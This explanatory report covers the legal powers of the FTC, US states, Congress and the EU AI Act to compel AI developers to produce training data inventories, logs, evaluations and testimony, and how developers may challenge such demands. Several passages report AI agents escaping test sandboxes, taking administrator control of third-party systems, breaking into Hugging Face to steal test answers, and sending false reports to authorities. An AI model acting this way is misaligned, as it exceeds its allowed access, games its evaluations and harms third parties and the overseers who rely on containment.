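# Compelling AI developers to hand over training records and internal evaluations

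## What regulators ask for, and who else may see it

AI developers keep extensive internal records of their training data, training runs, tests of finished models for dangerous abilities, and debates about whether to release a model. Authorities in the United States and the European Union increasingly order developers to hand over some of these records. A developer may have legal grounds to refuse part of an order, or to insist that what it hands over stay confidential. These grounds depend on the kind of record, who wants it, and what the recipient may do with it.

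### The FTC's demands of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that protects consumers and competition, sent civil investigative demands (CIDs) for documents to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A CID is an order that a US agency issues while it investigates, before any lawsuit. It works much like a subpoena, the general name for an order from a court, a grand jury or an agency to produce documents or testify, and press reports use the two terms interchangeably.

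The FTC's subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI ran to more than 50 pages each, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, the companies' safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials. Curi attributes these details to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations, but declined to add more. Anthropic then gave its own description in its S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before it first sells shares to the public. It listed consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing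 flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*.

The investigation began in the summer, and the FTC confirmed it on 30 September. By then both companies had reported incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers independently) escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. OpenAI had disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that House Democrats pressed both companies for answers in August, and that leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a safety accord at the White House on 29 September. The accord was voluntary, and the House Democrats, as the minority party, had no subpoena power. The FTC's letters, by contrast, were compulsory demands, meaning legal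 orders to produce records, answer questions or give access, backed by a penalty or a court.

On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). More organisations are due to receive demands later. One likely recipient is METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, which *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes as a prominent safety watchdog. A demand to METR would matter because an outside evaluator may hold its own copies of a developer's test results, which would let an agency seek the same records from either the developer or the evaluator.

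OpenAI responded to the October demands by promising to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. In its IPO filing, it also warned them more broadly of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

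### What the records contain

An incident in Anthropic's filing helps show why an investigator would want the underlying records. According to Almazora, four models broke out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic was running cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, and an error had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model version kept working on an impossible task and, in the process, found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system, gathered more credentials, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

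Someone who wanted to check that account would probably start with the usage logs, which record what users and a model wrote to each other and what the model did. An agent's log can include every command it issued and every reply it received, so the log of a 34-hour session could show the minute when the model obtained the password. It could also contain the personal data that the model viewed. The privacy problem is much larger with ordinary customers, who tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. A regulator that collects these conversations to learn about a company also learns a good deal about its users.

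An incident report is the company's own account, usually written soon after the event, of what went wrong, whom it harmed and what the company changed. It tends to contain the plainest admissions. If the company writes that the test environment should have been offline, an investigator learns the cause at once, and anyone who wants to sue for negligence has the outline of a claim.

Evaluation results show what a company knew and when. An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards that the developer runs or commissions. The result may be a score, such as the share of dangerous requests the model refused, or a written judgement that the model is safe enough to sell. If a test found a serious weakness in March and the model went on sale in April, the company can hardly claim it didn't know, though it may still argue that it fixed the weakness in between or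 that the test was unrealistic.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model fail or cause harm. A red-team report typically describes the attempts that worked, sometimes with the exact wording, so it is good evidence about the quality of the safeguards. It also shows readers how to get around them, at least until the developer has fixed the weaknesses. This is a reason to be careful about who reads the report, separate from any concern about the company's reputation.

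Training records are the documents and logs that show what data went into a model and how the training ran. A training-data inventory lists the datasets, and a good one also gives the source and licence of each, when the company obtained it and what the company filtered out. The inventory might show that the developer copied pirated books or collected personal data without permission. It might also show that the training data included a safety test's questions, in which case a good score on that test means little. The same list would show a competitor part of how the model was made.

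Software writes most of a training-run log as training proceeds, recording the computing power in use, the settings, the model's falling error rate, crashes and restarts, and intermediate copies of the model. An outsider can use these logs to check a company's statements about scale and timing. For instance, Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed a new model's pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) by over a month to improve its defences against theft. An outsider could use logs to confirm a gap between runs, but not the reason for it.

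The reasons for a release decision are more likely to turn up in internal messages, which can show who objected, what deadline the managers had in mind, and whether the person who approved the release had read the evaluation. Because staff write these messages quickly and for colleagues, they can be very damaging and are easy to misread. For example, an engineer's worst-case guess can look like a finding when a lawyer presents it.

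The FTC's role in policing deception helps explain its list. The agency can compare what a company told customers in its marketing materials with the company's own records of incidents and safeguards. Neither Curi's source nor Anthropic's description, as reported, mentions training-data inventories or users' conversations by name, although a demand that covers privacy and data protection could well include both.

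### Who receives them

Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on the same Wednesday that the FTC sent its demands. They alleged that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI therefore faced a federal investigation and state litigation at once, and the FTC and the states would be interested in much the same documents.

A regulator usually has to keep the records it receives confidential. The FTC cannot simply publish what it collects through a civil investigative demand (CID), but it can use the material in court and share it with other law-enforcement agencies that agree to protect it.

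An opponent in a US lawsuit gets records through discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other the relevant documents it asks for. A judge can order the opponent to keep them secret, but the opponent still reads them to help win the case, and documents used as evidence at trial often become public.

The public includes everyone else, such as customers, journalists, competitors, people trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and anyone who might later sue. Even if a court punishes a leak, people who have read the material will still know what it says.

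Records also pass between these recipients, usually becoming more public as they do. CIDs help the government gather evidence ahead of possible litigation, as Curi points out, so an agency that reads a document in confidence may later face the company in court. In its filing, Anthropic warned of claims for product liability, negligence and failure to warn, and a candid incident report would help a plaintiff in any of them. A developer's lawyers have to consider these later readers as soon as they receive a regulator's demand.

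### Four forms of compulsion

A CID is a one-off demand. The agency picks a company, usually because it suspects wrongdoing, and asks mainly for records that already exist. The company knows who is asking and roughly why, and it can object to particular items before it hands anything over.

A standing duty to report applies to every company in a class, even if no one suspects it of wrongdoing, and requires the company to write a document it might otherwise never have written. Curi reports that in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs, announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. If that mandate is legally binding, it is a standing duty to report.

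In an inspection or a test, officials or their experts examine the model themselves. They may question it, run it with its safeguards off, or look at the computers it runs on. The authority no longer depends on what the developer chose to measure, and it owns the resulting evidence. However, the developer has to give the authority access to the most valuable thing the company owns.

When a company must publish information, no one can limit who reads it. Anthropic's filing is an example, because a company that offers shares to the US public must tell investors about the risks. Its risk section ran to about 94 pages, Almazora notes, and the filing included evaluation failures that the company had not previously disclosed. Less than two weeks after the FTC asked for documents on security incidents as part of an investigation, anyone could read about some of those incidents in a prospectus.

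### An example demand

Real demands are long and largely confidential, so an invented one is easier to work with. Suppose an authority investigates a developer after one of its models has caused harm, and orders the company to produce six things. This order is called the example demand from here on.

- (a) An inventory of the data on which the company trained the model.
- (b) The logs of the training runs.
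- (c) A red-team report that the company's lawyers commissioned.
- (d) The evaluation that decided the model's release.
- (e) A sample of users' conversations with the model.
- (f) Testimony from the company's head of safety.

Items (c) and (d) may describe the same weakness in the model, but they differ in who ordered the work and why. Item (e) concerns people who are not party to the investigation and may never hear of it. Only item (f) requires a person to answer questions, and her interests may differ from the company's.

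### Privilege, waiver and confidentiality

A privilege is a legal right to withhold relevant evidence even when the demand for it is valid. Lawyer-client privilege, for example, covers confidential communications in which a client seeks legal advice or a lawyer gives it. The privilege against self-incrimination lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them. Every privilege keeps some of the truth from investigators, and legislators and judges accept this to protect something else, such as a client's freedom to speak openly to a lawyer. In the United States, a company that relies on lawyer-client privilege normally has to say so and give the date, author, recipients and general subject of each document it withholds, without revealing the contents. If the other side disputes the claim, a judge decides.

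Waiver is the loss of a privilege, usually because the holder showed the protected material to an outsider. If a company forwards its lawyer's memo to a business partner, it has not kept the memo secret, and an opponent can argue that the company has no right to withhold it from anyone else.

A duty of confidentiality requires someone who has information not to pass it on, but it does not generally entitle that person to refuse a valid demand. For example, an outside evaluator that has signed a secrecy agreement with a developer must keep the test results from the press, but the agreement does not by itself entitle it to refuse a subpoena.

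A company that received the example demand could claim privilege over the lawyers' red-team report, item (c), to keep the authority from reading it. It could also ask for confidential treatment of the data inventory, item (a), which would let the authority read the inventory but keep it from competitors. Relying on confidentiality can weaken a claim of privilege. If the company volunteers item (c) in return for a promise of secrecy, the report may stay out of the newspapers, but the next plaintiff may argue that the company waived privilege by showing it to an outsider, the authority.

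## Which authorities can demand what

Before a developer decides which items in a demand to contest, its lawyers need to know whether the authority had the power to make the demand. In the United States, that power comes mostly from consumer protection laws passed decades before chatbots existed. Three states have passed narrow requirements to report AI accidents, and several bills in Congress would go much further. The European Union put its powers over AI developers into one regulation, the AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to use the most important of them since 2 August 2026.

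### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 20 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. 57b-1) lets the FTC issue civil investigative demands. The agency may issue one when it has reason to believe that a person may have documents or information relevant to a possible violation of the laws it enforces. For AI companies, the suspected violation is usually an unfair or deceptive practice. The commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising the investigation, and one of them must sign the demand. The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply, and describe the documents clearly enough for the recipient to find them.

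Under section 20, the FTC can send a demand to any individual, company, association or other legal entity that it has reason to believe may have relevant information. It doesn't have to suspect the recipient of wrongdoing. So METR could receive a demand even though it is a nonprofit, a kind of organisation that the FTC usually can't sue.

A CID can order its recipient to produce documents and physical objects, write reports, answer written questions, and testify under oath. On paper, that covers the whole example demand. If the developer has never compiled a training-data inventory, item (a), the FTC can require a written report describing the data instead. It can also require the head of safety, item (f), to testify in person, accompanied by a lawyer. Section 20 does not clearly give FTC staff a right to test the model themselves. They can ask for test results, but only from tests that the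 developer or someone else chose to run.

The FTC cannot fine a company for ignoring a civil investigative demand. It has to ask a federal district court to enforce the demand, and until the court issues an order, a company that refuses mostly risks legal fees and lost goodwill. The company can be punished for contempt only if it disobeys that order. Disobeying it is also a crime under Section 10 of the FTC Act, punishable by up to a year in prison.

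Section 6(b) of the Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets the FTC order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct, practices and management. The agency can issue these orders without suspecting a violation, and it mostly uses them to study an industry. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they made money from users' engagement, how they developed and approved chatbot characters, and what they did with personal information from conversations.

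Some of those questions directly concern internal evaluations. But the company writes the special report itself, probably with its lawyers, so the agency gets a description of the tests unless it also asks for the underlying documents. A company that fails to file owes a daily fine starting 30 days after the FTC gives notice of the default. Congress originally set the fine at $100 a day, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, which would not trouble a company the size of Alphabet. A court order to file is the more serious threat. The FTC can also use what it learns from a study to open an investigation and then send CIDs.

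### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can usually order a company to produce records before suing. California's attorney general can subpoena documents and witnesses under the state's Government Code. Texas uses civil investigative demands much like the FTC's, and anyone who hides or destroys material to evade one risks a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in jail. In most states, as at the federal level, the main sanction is a court order to comply, followed by contempt if the company disobeys.

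The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on laws of this kind. Suing also allowed them to seek the company's records through discovery. An attorney general who hasn't sued still needs a connection to state law, normally that the company may have misled or harmed the state's residents. That connection is easy to show when a company claims its chatbot is safe for children, but harder when an agent escapes from a test and never deals with a customer.

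### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give developers of frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) a standing duty to report "critical safety incidents".

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The larger developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state's attorney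 general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a larger developer.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

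These laws may cover very few events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories in the definition require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and did so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

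Arnold and Llerena apply this to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the three categories that require harm.

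It is unclear whether the agents' behavior was deception. They got around restrictions and submitted stolen answers, but they could also be described as using every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't excuse OpenAI from reporting, since it designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke such deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and this break-in caused limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report an event that many observers found alarming.

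That reading looks right on the quoted wording. The definition is awkward, though, because a developer often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or revealed a greater risk of catastrophe, until someone has investigated it. The state may therefore learn nothing about the incidents where an investigation would be most useful.

Even a report that the law requires can be little more than a date and a brief summary. It wouldn't have to explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, or whether similar things had happened before. An investigator would look for those answers in the usage logs and the incident file, but the duty to report doesn't cover those records. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers for this purpose, and authority to change by regulation what developers must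 report. They also object that some of the state laws restrict what officials may pass on from assessments of internal use, so a warning relevant to national security could stay in a state agency in Illinois.

### The White House's instruction to report

The Super Intelligence Force announced its reporting mandate on 9 October 2026. Anthropic had just told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police also reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false homicide tip. None of this appears to have injured anyone, so the state reporting laws may well not have covered it.

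The task force's leaders called reporting "not optional" and a national security obligation, but they cite no statute or regulation and name no penalty in their full statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces. The closest they come to a legal basis is mentioning a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the September accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed that voluntary accord, which deals with internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding". *Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' EO, Industry Accord* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the executive order he signed alongside it adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term, which is why the task force addresses "SI companies".

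A president cannot create a legal duty for private companies just by announcing one. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills, the Supreme Court held that the president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution. The task force has not pointed to either. When Trump named its leader in early October, he said it would reach out to consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful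 attempts to get around a model's safeguards). But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

R&D World reports that earlier in 2026 Trump signed an order, also voluntary, that let developers submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. In May he had scrapped a nearly identical order hours before the signing ceremony, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks told him that its 90-day window would slow American companies in their competition with China.

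The Biden administration took a firmer legal route, using the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The 1950 law lets the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports and records, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. A president could try this route again, though the relevant sections expire unless Congress renews them.

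Based on what the task force has published, a company that disobeyed the October instruction by staying silent would break no identifiable law, but it would be taking a risk. The FTC's chair helps lead the task force and can send civil investigative demands. The federal government also buys AI services and can write reporting duties into its contracts. If a company tells its customers that it reports every incident but doesn't, the FTC might treat that as deception.

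### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. The sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) notes that they drew the text from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

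The bill sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The government would get most of its information through outside auditors. A large developer would have to hire one every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework, and give the auditor timely access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the job. The developer could make the auditor read sensitive material on site and forbid copying. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge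 whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. This organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before officials saw it.

On request, the very large developer and its verifier would have to show the unredacted report and supporting materials to the Attorney General and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Which items in the example demand these officials could see would depend on the verifier's work. They could presumably see the evaluation that decided the model's release, item (d), if the verifier relied on it. The training-run logs, item (b), wouldn't count as supporting material if the verifier never looked at them. But the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident,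 and the verifier would then have reason to look at the logs.

Frontier developers of every size would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If an incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than the states'. It includes loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it behaves), even if no one is hurt. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define the term, and Arnold and Llerena warn that loss of control is hard to prove and arguably doesn't describe that incident.

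A violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as a new violation. But the penalty clause for very large developers covers only the duties it lists, which include giving the verifier access but not keeping records or giving the government access to unredacted material. A company that refused the Attorney General this access would therefore face a lawsuit for an injunction, and contempt if it disobeyed the injunction, rather than the daily fines it could owe for shutting out its verifier. The omission may be a drafting error.

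The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by 17 September 2026, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model without taking part. The department could ask for the code, training data, weights, and details of the model's design and training. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill goes well beyond records, because an official with the weights and code could run the model without the developer's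 help.

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let private parties compel disclosure. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained a model on their work could ask the clerk of a federal court for a subpoena, without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to produce copies of the works it used, or records that identify them. If it refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. A developer with a good inventory, item (a), could answer such a subpoena fairly easily, but one without an inventory might face the presumption and would struggle to rebut it.

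### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting largely through its AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems (AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education). The Act applies to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

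Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to request the technical documentation that a provider must already keep under the Act, and any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The AI Office may first ask questions informally in a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A formal request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A panel of independent scientific experts can also prompt a request if it shows that it needs the information for its work.

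The documentation covers much of the example demand. An annex to the Act lists its contents, including where the training data came from, how the provider selected and filtered it, and how much computing power and time the training took. Providers of models with systemic risk, a category that normally begins at 10^25 training operations, must add detailed evaluation results and describe any red-teaming. The Commission can therefore expect to find the substance of items (a) and (d), and some of (b), in existing documentation. It could request item (e), a sample of users' conversations, only as additional information, and would have to show why the sample was necessary. It could not obtain most of item (f), because Article 91 gives it no power to question an employee under oath.

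Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so when the documents are insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can demand access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software sends requests to a model, or through other technical means, including the source code. It must also state its reasons and a deadline for these demands. The power to have a model tested, even for dangers the developer never tested for, is the main one the Commission has that the FTC probably lacks.

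Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to answer, gives a misleading answer, or doesn't give access to the model. It doesn't need a court's approval first, though the company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice. The FTC has to go to a judge before it can punish anyone for ignoring a CID.

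Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to request, evaluate and fine began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission sets the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines, including the selection of outside experts, in implementing rules. Article 91 does not require the Commission to announce a request, so a developer could be answering one without the public knowing.

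For high-risk systems, Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the documentation and to the datasets that the provider used for training, validation and testing, as far as their tasks require it. Officials can therefore examine the data itself, rather than just the description that a general-purpose provider has to include in its documentation. To get source code, an authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have exhausted the other ways of checking or found them insufficient.

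These powers will be of little use until the duties on high-risk systems apply, because authorities will have little compliance to check. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay doesn't apply to general-purpose models.

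### How long developers must keep the records

A power to demand records is of little use if the developer has deleted them. No general US federal law requires AI developers to keep their evaluations or logs. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the redacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers and their verifiers to keep each unredacted assessment, with the supporting material, for at least five years. Large developers would have to keep their annual audit reports while they have a frontier model in use and for five years afterward.

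The EU's periods are longer. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, though they may delete the logs the system generates after as little as six months. If a provider of a general-purpose model is based outside the Union, its representative there must also keep the technical documentation available for ten years. A provider has to document how the training went, but nothing clearly obliges it to keep the complete raw logs of its training runs, item (b).

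Under US federal law (18 U.S.C. 1519), anyone who knowingly destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years. But a developer that deletes records on a short schedule before an investigation begins can lawfully have very little to hand over.

### The powers side by side

| Authority | Records within reach | Trigger | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
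| FTC, civil investigative demand | Documents, objects, written answers, testimony | Reason to believe that the recipient may have information about a possible violation | Court order, then contempt |
| FTC, section 6(b) order | Special reports and written answers | No suspicion necessary | Small daily fine after notice; court order |
| State attorneys general | Documents and testimony, depending on the state | Possible violation of state law | State court order, then contempt; further penalties in some states |
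| California, SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Critical safety incident; regular schedule for larger developers | Up to $1 million per violation for larger developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Incident reports | Critical safety incident | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House task force | Incident reports | Any incident involving a company's model | None stated |
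| Commerce Department and Attorney General, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Verifiers' reports and supporting material; incident reports to Commerce | Official request; critical safety incident | Up to $1 million a day for most violations; injunction for refusing officials the supporting material |
| Energy Department, Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Code, training data, weights, details of training | Request under a mandatory testing programme | At least $1 million a day |
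| Copyright owners, TRAIN Act (bill) | Copies or records of works used in training | Good-faith belief that the developer used the owner's work | Presumption that the developer copied it |
| European Commission, AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | Technical documentation, further information, access to the model and its source code | Need to assess compliance; investigation of systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
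| National authorities, AI Act Article 74 | Documentation and datasets of high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | Supervision of a high-risk system | National fines within the AI Act's limits |

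## How broad a demand may be, and how it is challenged

A developer may accept that an agency has the power to demand records and still object that a particular demand is too broad. In the United States, this objection starts from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and normally requires officers to get a judge's warrant first. It gives a company little protection against an order to produce documents, because no officers enter the building, the company's own staff collect the records, and a judge can hear the company's objections before it hands anything over.

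### The test for documents

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Okla. Press Pub. Co. v. Walling* (1946). A federal labour official wanted records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether federal wage and hour law covered them and whether they had broken it. The publishers called this a fishing expedition because nobody had charged them with anything. The Court said that an order for records is a search only in a figurative sense, so the official needed neither a charge nor the probable cause that a warrant requires. One subpoena asked for all documents showing every employee's hours and wages since October 1938, and the Court found it specific enough.

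In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC demand made without any evidence of a breach. The FTC had told salt producers to stop certain pricing practices and had accepted their reports of compliance. About four years later, it demanded detailed new reports under section 6(b). Two producers refused, and they too called the demand a fishing expedition. Justice Robert Jackson assumed they were right but still ruled for the FTC. He reasoned that courts can act only on disputes that someone brings to them, but an agency is more like a grand jury, which may investigate on mere suspicion or just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

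Courts still use the *Morton Salt* test, under which a judge will enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The FTC could not use a CID to check whether a developer had underpaid its taxes, because Congress gave that job to another agency. A demand is definite enough if its recipient can tell which documents it covers. Judges measure relevance against the agency's stated purpose, and they usually accept the agency's view of how far its investigation extends.

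A company can also challenge a demand as too burdensome, but this is hard to prove. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said courts would not cut back a demand unless compliance threatened to disrupt or seriously hinder the business's normal operations. A company that trains models on tens of thousands of chips will have trouble showing that copying files would do that.

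Courts limit how broad a demand may be. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), reproduced on FindLaw, the FTC claimed unlimited access to tobacco companies' papers. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected the claim, writing that the agency had to show grounds for its demand. In *Morton Salt*, the Court was much more permissive, but it still cited *American Tobacco* as an example of an investigation too sweeping and too unrelated to its proper subject for a court to allow.

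### The duty to name the conduct

Companies have had more success challenging demands under the statutes than under the Constitution. The best example is the D.C. Circuit's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2017) (*ACICS*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices lenders, sent a CID to a nonprofit that accredits for-profit colleges. The bureau sought a list of every college the group had accredited since 2010, the names of people who had reviewed 21 specified schools, and testimony about seven of those schools.

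Those requests were fairly precise, but the CFPB described its purpose only as investigating "unlawful acts and practices in connection with accrediting for-profit colleges". Its statute requires a CID to state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law that applies. The court held that the CFPB had stated neither, because it never said which acts it was investigating and it cited a general ban on unfair practices together with any other consumer finance law. A judge who doesn't know what conduct the agency is investigating can't decide whether the agency has authority over it, or whether a list of colleges is relevant to it.

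The FTC Act states this requirement in the same words, so *ACICS* matters directly to AI developers. A CID that described its subject as "unlawful practices in connection with developing artificial intelligence" would probably not meet the requirement, but one that described it as "statements to customers that the model refuses requests for help with violence" probably would.

The agency doesn't have to keep the subject narrow, though. According to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, a district judge enforced a CFPB demand to a student-loan company that listed five activities, together covering everything the company did. The judge found no rule against investigating a whole business. An agency that loses on this ground can also write a better notice and try again. The D.C. Circuit expressly left that possibility open, so a developer that wins may only delay the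 demand.

### Making an objection

A company's lawyers normally begin by calling the agency's staff. The FTC's rules require a meeting within 14 days, and the commissioners will not consider objections the company did not raise at that meeting. Most disputes end at this stage, because staff want usable documents soon and can agree to narrower wording, later deadlines or delivery in batches.

If the talks fail, the company can petition the commissioners to limit or quash the demand. It must file within 20 days of receiving the demand, or by the compliance date if that comes first, though staff can extend the deadline. The commissioners are the same body that authorised the investigation. Petitions normally become public, so a company that wants to keep the investigation quiet has a reason not to file one.

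A company that doesn't first ask the agency to narrow a demand may lose the chance to challenge its breadth in court. The salt producers in *Morton Salt* denied that the FTC had the power to issue its order but never asked the agency to narrow it, so the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the order was excessive. The Court said that the producers should have offered the FTC evidence about the records and the cost of producing them, so that the agency could correct any excess or defend its request.

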